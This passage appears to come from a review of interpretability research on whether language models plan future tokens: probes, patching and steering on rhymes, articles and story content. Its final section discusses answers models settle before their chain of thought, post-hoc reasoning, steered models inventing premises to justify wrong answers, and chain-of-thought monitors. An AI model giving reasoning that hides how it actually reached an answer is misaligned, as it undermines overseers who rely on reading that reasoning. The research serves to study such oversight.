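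### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons an activation can contain information about a later token. In pre-caching, the model computes something that does not help it predict the next token but will help at later positions. With breadcrumbs, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later. The Madison Square Garden example fits breadcrumbs well, because a model that represents New York City in order to write "New" already has the information it needs to predict "York".

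Ordinary training can produce either. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The total loss adds up the losses ℓ(j) at every position j. Later positions read earlier activations through attention, so what the model computes at position i affects the loss at i and at every position after it. If θ(i) stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the training signal is

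gradient = Σ over i, Σ over j ≥ i, of ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i)

The terms with j > i train the model to compute information at position i that will be useful at position j. Wu and colleagues keep only the terms with j = i, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but its training never shaped them for later use. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much this pre-caching helps.

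They first tested this on an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. At each position, a small transformer receives a random number x and a biased coin flip. On heads, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and on tails it repeats the current number. It is efficient to compute sin(10x) as soon as x arrives, even though the current answer never uses it. Models with ordinary training did this, and linear probes could read the value from the first layer. With heads on 10 percent of flips, the ordinary models had a scaled loss of 0.016, against 0.97 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary models computed the value in advance even with heads on only 1 percent of flips, when there is a 90 percent chance that none of the next ten positions will use it.

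The gap was much smaller on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch, once with ordinary training and once with myopic training. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, so the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13 percent more probability on average. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the reduction in loss that the ordinary model got from reading earlier text. This supports breadcrumbs as the main explanation at this size.

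The gap grew with size in the open Pythia models tested, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run started from a model with ordinary training and continued training it in one of the two ways, so the results do not show what a large model would learn from myopic training alone. All the training texts were 64 tokens long, so the experiment did not test preparation over longer distances. Current models are far larger, and the trend suggests that pre-caching matters more in them, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

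Other training methods directly reward models for predicting further ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) compared ordinary models with models trained to predict several future tokens at once. Linear probes on the second group predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead more accurately, but those models were often worse at predicting the next token.

### How quickly the forecast fades

Ma and Rui measured how far ahead linear probes can predict ordinary text. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and trained probes to predict the token k positions ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that uses only word frequency.

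This is a useful reference point for claims about long-range planning, though it covers only exact tokens and linear probes. Pal and colleagues recovered about twice as much from the same activations with a learned prompt as with linear probes, so a stronger readout might work more than eight tokens ahead.

The distance also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes and measured mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable tells you about another:

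I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when A and B are independent, and it is one bit when both take two equally likely values and each determines the other. Activations have too many dimensions for a direct calculation, so the researchers trained a separate network to assign each one a code from a limited set. A was the code for the model's computation on the prompt, and B was the code for the last-layer activation at a later token.

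They trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. When the models continued sentences from an invented grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. The other task was to find a path between two nodes of a graph, given a shuffled list of its connections, and here the information stayed high along the path. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

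Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. When the paths were short, the prompt's activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unchosen correct path as with the decoy. When the paths were longer, the ratio fell to 1.45, and the model solved only 60 percent of the graphs.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, with good reason. A graph nearly determines its correct paths, so a summary of the prompt will share information with later steps even if the model works those steps out only when it reaches them. In the grammar, many continuations are possible, so the prompt determines less of what follows.

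Models that can write out their reasoning may have less need to look ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried to read the final answer from a model's hidden states while it worked out whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. Their readout stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit.

### Properties of a whole reply

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the prompt's activations to predict six properties of the reply rather than its exact tokens.

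| Property | What the prompt asks for | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An ordinary reply to a question | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | A maths solution in numbered steps | Number of steps |
| Animal | One more sentence of a story, with a new animal in it | Which of four animals |
| Final answer | A short explanation, then a multiple-choice answer | Which of five options |
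| Correctness | Analysis, then an answer to a hard question | Whether the answer is right |
| Stance | Discussion of a factual claim, then a verdict | Whether the verdict fits the facts |

Dong and colleagues used four families of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, each in a pretrained version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The models always chose the most likely token, so each prompt had one reply and one label. They discarded replies that revealed the property at the start, such as those with an animal in the first two words. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

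The probes predicted all six properties to some degree. Their forecasts of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-following models and more weakly in the raw ones. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing. Accuracy dropped but stayed above chance when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as a different collection of short stories, which makes it less likely that they had only learned quirks of one dataset. Within each model family, forecasts were better for larger models.

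To enlarge the dataset, however, Dong and colleagues also cut replies off partway, several tokens before the revealing word, and used the activations there. The main scores may therefore mix forecasts made from the prompt with easier ones made later in the reply.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of an answer, at evenly spaced points during the reply. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models begin with an outline, then concentrate on local wording, and return to the outline as the revealing word approaches. But if most of the cut-off points were close to the revealing word, the probes had few training examples from the middle of replies, which alone could cause the dip.

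Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens before writing them. The raw models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and those of most instruction-following models were only slightly better. The probes did much better. From this test, which covered only length, Dong and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about the coming reply than the models can report. The comparison favors the probes, though, because they learned from many labelled examples while the models had at most a few. The models have also probably seen little text that gives lengths in tokens, since people rarely measure text that way.

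### Replacing the activation the probe reads

Hanna and Ameisen argue that Dong and colleagues found decodable information rather than planning. To check whether the models use that information, they repeated the animal experiment in an appendix. They took 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and made the same request for one more sentence with a new animal. They kept only the replies that used one of the model's four most common animals, which usually left at least 600.

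The probing result was replicated on the one model that both studies used, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. Probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, while guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. In the Qwen3 family, probes scored near 0.6 on the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and below 0.5 on the others.

They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model answered the first prompt, they replaced its activations at the last prompt token with those from the second prompt, at every layer. If the model's choice of animal depended on what the probe had found there, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It switched in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model tested, and in more than 70 percent of cases the animal didn't change. Some of the switches may have been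 luck, because a disturbance that pushed the model to one of the other three animals at random would produce the right one a third of the time.

The text of the replies also showed little sign of preparation. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

The patch changed only one position, so the model could still read the rest of the first prompt, including the story's opening sentence. The result doesn't rule out that the model chooses an animal early and stores the choice elsewhere or in several places. Llama-3, the only model from the original study that Hanna and Ameisen tested, also responded to the patch more often than the other models. Still, the experiment shows that the activation the probe reads mostly doesn't control which animal the model writes. A simpler explanation is that the opening sentence makes some animals more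 likely than others, and that the probe detects this from the prompt while the model does so later, when it reaches the word.

### Does the activation add anything to the text?

If that explanation is right, a probe that reads only the text should forecast about as well as one that reads activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on longer stories. Four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model then marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. An event could have more than one label.

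Jung and colleagues used linear probes on activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. In all four models, the probes' predictions for at least the next four events beat a baseline based only on how common each label was. They also trained the same kind of probe on embeddings of the story so far, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from the text alone. The activation probes predicted the next event better than the embedding probes, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but had no reliable advantage for later events. The probes may predict later events simply because the story so far makes some developments more likely, as when an unresolved quarrel makes a later change in a relationship probable. A stronger text-only predictor might also shrink the advantage for the next event.

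They also steered two of the models along the probe's direction for changes between characters. In OLMo, a fairly strong push raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and an equal push the other way lowered it by 24. They applied the push at every token of the story, so the result does not show that OLMo uses this direction when nobody intervenes. In Gemma, stronger pushes either way lowered the share and often made the text break down, even though Gemma's activations had given the most accurate forecasts of the four models.

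## Do language models pick a word early and write towards it?

Replacing the activation that a probe had read rarely changed which animal a model put in its story. But a model has little reason to choose the animal early, because many openings can lead to any animal. Choosing a word early would help more in writing the second line of a couplet, which must end on a rhyme and still make sense, or in picking between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. Researchers have therefore looked in these cases for plans that models actually use.

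### What each intervention can prove

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activations, usually by setting a feature to zero. If the predicted behaviour disappears and little else changes, the model was using that feature on that prompt. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may carry the same information.

In activation patching, if the output follows the inserted activation, the patched position carries information that can determine the output. The inserted values are realistic, but their combination with the model's other activations may not be. If a poem's first line ends in "fright" and the patch comes from a poem whose first line ends in "fear", the later layers receive traces of both. Ma and Rui acknowledge that such a patch might affect the output only because it was inserted at a place the model doesn't normally read from.

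Steering is the easiest test to over-interpret. In the toy example from the first section, "yes" activations averaged (2.5, 1.5) and "no" activations averaged (0.5, 1.5). Suppose the later layers use only the second number. A probe can still separate the two groups by the first number. Patching an average "yes" activation into a "no" run doesn't change the output, because the second number stays at 1.5. But a logistic probe fitted to noisy data might learn the direction (2, 0.5), and steering along it with a strength of 4 adds 2 to the second number. This changes the output, even though the second number never distinguished "yes" prompts from "no" prompts.

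More generally, let r be the direction that later layers read, w the steering direction, and d the difference between the model's own activations on two prompts. If the later layers respond linearly, then

effect of steering = α (r · w)

effect of the natural difference = r · d

Successful steering shows that r · w is nonzero. The unperturbed model relies on the information only if r · d is also nonzero, and steering along an arbitrary w doesn't test that.

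Matched controls, like the random directions in earlier steering experiments, guard against mistaking the effects of any large disturbance for the effects of a specific intervention. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at a rhyme word with zeros, and separately with an activation from a sentence about the weather. Both replacements rarely, if ever, produced the target rhyme, while patches from a poem with that rhyme produced it up to 96 percent of the time on one pair of prompts. Controls like these show that the content of the intervention matters, but not that the unperturbed model relied on that content. The most direct evidence for reliance comes from removing something the model had computed for itself.

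### One word ahead: "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model internally represents a word at least two tokens before writing it, and that representation causes it to write the word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation might prevent it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

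The main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun but depends on it. "A" is much more common than "an", so a model that ignores the noun and always writes "a" will usually be right.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" correctly more than 80 percent of the time. The two smallest never wrote "an". Accuracy on "an" sentences rose through the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and only the largest got more than 80 percent of them right. To check whether the smaller models didn't know the later word, Hanna and Ameisen used a parallel task in which a model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and has to write "is" before "1". Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction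 but still produced text like "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, sparse features explain the choice of "an" in three steps:

1. At the word "is", features that represent "accountant" become active.
2. These activate other features that promote the article "an".
3. The article features raise the score of "an", and the model writes it.

To test this on many sentences, the researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either directly promoted the planned word or responded most strongly to texts that, in most cases, contained that word. Setting these features to zero on sentences that a model had completed correctly lowered the probability of the right article when that article was "an". Multiplying them by five on sentences that a model had got wrong sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion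 parameters. Neither intervention did much when the right article was "a". Setting random features to zero occasionally hurt performance, and multiplying random features did not help.

The ablation is stronger evidence than the multiplication, because removing something the model had computed makes the right answer less likely. The multiplication shows only that the model would respond if the features were stronger.

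An "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, without acting through the article features. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen at their original values, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, so most of the original effect passes through the article features. A model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, so that choosing "an" just starts that word. But the same kind of planning features appeared for "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is less plausible.

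When the mid-sized models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The smallest models rarely had any active. Those smaller models seem to have parts of the mechanism but fail to activate it reliably.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) supports the first step of this account with only observational evidence. It applies the method of *Future Lens* at the position where a model chooses the article. In late layers, the forecast of the next word agreed with the model's own prediction up to about 90 percent of the time, counting the top five guesses. Agreement was far lower for random tokens. The test included only cases where the model's predictions of both the article and the next word matched the text, which favours predictable nouns.

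Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of the same behaviour in much smaller models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart". They steered the models from one answer to the other by adding a difference-of-means direction at a single token, the question mark. In every model, steering away from a noun that takes "an" and towards one that takes "a" made "an" less common and "a" more common. This is compatible with the failures Hanna and Ameisen found in small models, because a model can shift towards the right article and still choose the wrong one most of the time.

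### The rabbit at the line break

The distance is longer in couplets, where the rhyming word comes an average of about eight tokens after the line break in Ma and Rui's data. At roughly that distance, their probes on ordinary text stopped doing better than a word-frequency baseline.

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They report that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had set out to show that the model does not plan its rhymes. They expected one path in the network to handle the last word's meaning and another its sound, with the two meeting only when the model reached that word.

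The researchers then changed those features and let Claude write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the final word also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which fits the new ending. This is evidence of both forward and backward planning. In another test, they injected the concept "green", and Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

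These two experiments support different conclusions. Claude had represented "rabbit" without any help, so suppressing it tests whether the model relied on it. Claude had no reason to consider "green", so injecting it shows only that the model can write towards a word that someone has placed there. The success rate usually quoted comes from injections. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the Anthropic team tried them on 25 poems, and the injected word appeared in the new line 70 percent of the time. He also notes that the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Claude may not have planned in the other half, or the team's sparse features may not have included the words it planned. Suppression and injection had an effect at the line break but not at other tokens.

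Anthropic later repeated the poem on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. Such descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers tested this one. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They used the difference between the two activations to steer Opus at the line break.

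"Rabbit" disappeared once the steering vector reached half the length of the original activation, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Patching, which replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, did not change Opus's rhyme. It did consistently change Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme when the researchers used the layer where the earlier team had found the plan. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer or extend over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activation may have lost some information. The steering result therefore doesn't settle how much Opus depends on that one activation.

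### Couplets in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated the test on models whose weights anyone can download. Maar and colleagues collected first lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They steered the models from one family to another in the same way, using a strength of 1.5 at one token near the end of the first line.

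Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. In one example, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, without steering, followed a first line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in that model and in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters.

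What a steering result means depends on the position steered. The second line must rhyme with the last word of the first, so changing that word's activation is close to changing the prompt. Any model that rhymes has to use that word, perhaps only when it reaches the end of the second line. Steering at the line break is more informative because the model could store a result of its own there. *What's the Plan?* treats last-word steering as evidence of forward planning. This fits the literal definition, but a model that improvises its rhymes would pass the same test.

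Maar and colleagues tested backward planning differently. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the final rhyme word, and had the model complete them without the first line. If the model had prepared for the rhyme, the remaining words should still lead to it. For example, the model should tend to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", which rhymed with the missing first line. All 23 models produced the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When the researchers had steered the line towards another rhyme family, the models produced that family at a similar rate.

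Something other than planning could explain these results. A model might start looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line and keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit. That line would also lead naturally to its last word, but the test would then detect preparation over a few words at most.

In Hanna and Ameisen's circuits for couplets, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shows little sign of the rhyme when it begins the second line. Towards the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then copies features for the sound of the first rhyme, such as "-ayed", into the second line, where they promote a word like "laid".

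Researchers tested for forward planning by multiplying the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and those of another rhyme by 7. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then wrote the new rhyme up to 40 percent of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the largest model rhymes correctly about 60 percent of the time without intervention.

Their test of backward planning used two versions of the second line, the one the model had written originally and the one it wrote when steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each and had the model complete it while still steering towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both versions. Without steering, it still completed the steered version with the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. Steering had changed the words before the rhyme, but not in a way that made the new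 rhyme more likely.

Both groups tested Qwen3 models, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they made different comparisons. Maar and colleagues measured whether a line leans towards its rhyme more than expected by chance, which can detect a slight tendency. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether one line suits the rhyme better than another while they steered the model towards that rhyme, and strong steering could hide a small difference between the lines. Together, the results are consistent with weak, mostly local preparation in these models.

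Hanna and Ameisen found some direct evidence for local preparation. In a minority of couplets, features promoted one particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" ahead of the phrase "in the night". The researchers used these features to steer the models on 100 unrelated passages from children's stories. The models often produced the word, and among the outputs that made sense, larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around it. Few outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the phrase to fit it.

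### A rhyme that moves to the line break

Ma and Rui directly compared decoding and causal use in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, their rhyme probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line, and this advantage grew with model size. The largest Llama has 70 billion parameters, far more than the models Hanna and Ameisen studied with transcoders.

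For patching, they used five pairs of first lines that differed in the last word. In one pair, the lines ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They ran a model on the "fright" version, inserted an activation from the "fear" version and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". They sampled 20 completions of each pair at every layer.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in early layers but lost its effect around layer 30. At the same depth, patching the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it redirected 63 percent of the completions. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 percent, because there were only five pairs and the rate varied between them from 40 to 90 percent. Patching the line break had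 a much smaller effect in all 13 other models.

Ma and Rui traced the move to attention heads that read from the last word and write to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head did nothing, but replacing the outputs of the five heads that attended most strongly to the last word redirected 46 percent of the completions. In a stricter test, they patched only the last word, recorded what the five heads then wrote at the line break, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise untouched run. This redirected 57 percent of the completions, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

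This evidence partly answers the worry that the line break influences the rhyme only when someone patches it. After layer 30, changing the last word no longer changes the rhyme, so by then the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else. The line break is the only position where patching starts to change the rhyme instead. Ma and Rui would still like a test that intervenes on the five heads in other ways.

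Their measure counts any word that rhymes with the new line, so it doesn't show that Gemma has chosen a specific word. Gemma may have stored only the sound that the line must end on. The evidence for a specific word at the line break, "rabbit" rather than any word ending in "-abbit", comes from Claude. Maar and colleagues saw something similar to the Gemma 3 result in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Two of that model's attention heads attend to the last word and line break of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the line. In four couplets, copying just those heads' steered outputs reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the steering effect on the choice of continuation.

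### Smaller models and a misplaced replication

Jacopin's results on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion) show how a convincing intervention can mislead. One prompt was a four-line verse whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line, "And found a hidden passage", is missing its final word. He suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability that the model would write "around" next stayed near 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it jumped to 0.457.

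This single spike looks like the one in Claude, but it occurs at a different position. Claude's spike was at the line break, with most of a line still to come, while Jacopin's was at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. The first version of the paper presented the spike as a replication, but the July 2026 revision reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

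*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) extended the test to 444 rhyme pairs and 8,640 complete lines in small open models, and found no influence of the line break on the rhyme. It also explains that the spike was misleading because any direction that promotes a word takes effect at the position from which the model predicts the next word, whatever the model was doing there before. Only the size of the effect depended on the feature. The conclusion is that the tested models choose the rhyme when they write it, although the test could have missed a plan that is spread over several positions or that these features don't capture.

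Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also found improvisation in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They set two conditions for a feature to count as part of a plan:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature promotes a token that the model will write later.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and the later token disappears from the output.

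Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where some responded to the sound and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Anthropic's researchers had expected to find roughly this circuit in Claude.

The same small model did show signs of planning when it wrote computer programs. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required writing a comma after the list's name and, a few tokens later, the index "1". A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model chose the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In other tasks, and sometimes at neighbouring tokens in the same program, the model improvised.

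The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If suppressing a feature makes the model write a different program, a later token will often disappear simply because the program is different. Nainani and colleagues remove some of these false positives by excluding cases where the output turns to nonsense or the later token already appears in the prompt. Comparing the results with equally strong changes to unrelated features would guard against false positives better.

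### Why Claude and the open models might differ

Model size may explain some of the difference in planning, but not all of it. Planning increases with size in Hanna and Ameisen's models, and *Planning or Improvisation?* estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models it tested. But the line break matters in Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters and not in Llama with 70 billion. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one. However, the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and show no effect at the line break.

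The sparse feature sets also differ in size. Jacopin lists 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and at most 2.5 million for the open models he used. A smaller set is more likely to lack a feature for the planned word, in which case the method would miss a real plan. This could explain some of the negative results from sparse features, but not those from patching, which doesn't use them.

Researchers have also looked for different things. Anthropic's researchers showed that Claude *can* hold a planned word, which it did in about half of the poems, and they studied some of those poems in detail. The open-model studies mostly report averages over many couplets, which would make occasional planning harder to detect. All the evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic, which makes it, and nobody outside the company can rerun the experiments on the same model.

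Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan backwards. If the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model goes on to predict the noun from the correct article. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote. They suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan.

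Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models further trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Similarly, Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma solved programming tasks that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. They conclude that further training refined an existing ability. Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, which would require comparing checkpoints of one model from before and after that stage of training.

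## Is the answer settled before the chain of thought?

A model might choose a rhyme at a line break, only a few words before writing it. When a model writes a chain of thought, its answer may come hundreds or thousands of tokens after the prompt. Some people hope to oversee AI systems by reading this reasoning, assuming the model uses it to reach its answer. That assumption is wrong if the model has already settled on its answer when the reasoning begins.

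Cox and colleagues call an answer pre-committed if the model determines it before its chain of thought, and they call the text that follows post-hoc reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning can be sound. A doctor who recognises a rash at a glance can still give good reasons for the diagnosis, but a doctor who gets the diagnosis wrong might give equally fluent reasons for it.

### Yes-or-no questions in small models

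Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from a few stated facts, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

Besides probing the colon that ends the prompt, the researchers tested how much the answers depend on the reasoning, using 50 correct answers for each model and task. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The last three columns below are averages over the five models.

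| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1 point | 7% | 68% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99 to 1.00 | none | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 10 points | 6% | 32% |

On the anachronism and social tasks, the probes are almost perfect and reasoning adds little accuracy on average, so the reasoning probably does little to produce the answers. Cox and colleagues attribute the weaker probes on logical deduction to reasoning being useful there, since an activation from before the reasoning cannot contain an answer the model works out while writing. Their results only partly support this explanation. Reasoning helps almost as much on sports, where four of the five probes scored above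 0.9. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) but also had the most accurate probe.

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that most answers do not depend on it. But the model can still compute an answer after the ellipsis, so the test shows that it can answer without reasoning, not that it has an answer by the colon. On logical deduction, the models kept 94 percent of their answers although the probes did poorly. On sports, by contrast, Gemma 2 9B's probe scored 0.96, yet 52 percent of the model's answers changed without the reasoning.

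Corrupted reasoning changed the most answers on anachronisms, the task where the probes performed best. So an answer that probes can predict very accurately before the chain of thought can still change when the reasoning contradicts it.

### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the models use the direction the probe found, Cox and colleagues took questions the models had answered correctly and pushed the models' activations along that direction towards the wrong answer. In every case, this flipped more answers than random pushes of the same length did. The margin was widest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, mainly because random pushes affected them less. Random pushes generally flipped about half of the answers, as guessing would on a yes-or-no question.

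Steering also changed the reasoning. Another model, GPT-5-mini, checked the reasoning behind the flipped answers for false premises and for conclusions that did not follow. In some cases the steered model made up a premise to fit the wrong answer. For example, one model steered towards "yes" on a sports question wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were right but the conclusion did not follow. One model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

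These cases are a minority. In a random sample of 200 judgements, 47 had invented premises and a conclusion that followed from them, and 40 had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Another 108 had both faults, and the judge labelled the remaining five sound. When the judge classified the same 200 again, 81.5 percent of the labels matched the first ones.

One objection is that strong pushes damage the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply that random pushes of equal size have less effect, and that inventing a premise to fit a conclusion takes intact reasoning. This answers the objection for the 47 cases with invented premises, but not for the 108, which look much more like damage. Another objection is that steering changes what the model writes, and the text then changes the answer. They reply that the answer sometimes changes even though the text still supports the original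 one. This answers the objection for the 40 cases where that happens, but the invented premises are what we would expect if the objection were right.

Cox and colleagues concede that their steering also acts on the tokens where the model writes its answer, so it may bias the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. The steering also starts only after the colon, so it never changes the activation that the probe reads. The experiment shows that the models respond to this direction, but not whether the information at the colon fixes the answer. Steering results on rhymes have the same limit. The direction may not store an answer at all. When they applied the logit lens to it on the anachronism task, they found words such as "impossible". They conclude that the direction represents general concepts like plausibility, from which the answer follows.

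Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The probes were considerably weaker than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any answers, even on anachronisms. They suspect that reasoning models compute more of the answer while they write the chain of thought. However, this result comes from one model and one steering method, and a failure to steer does not show that the model ignores the early information.

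### Three forecasts from partial reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option questions. The questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

The researchers compared three ways to forecast the final answer at each point in the reasoning. An attention probe predicted it from the activations up to that point. The researchers also forced an answer by cutting off the reasoning, making the model answer immediately, and reading the probability it gave to each letter. Finally, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as a monitor that read the reasoning so far and named the answer the text pointed to, or none if there was no clear sign. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question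 itself.

Linear probes on single tokens failed at this task, as the first section described. The researchers suggest that no single token reliably carries the answer throughout a long chain of thought, because the information changes at particular tokens.

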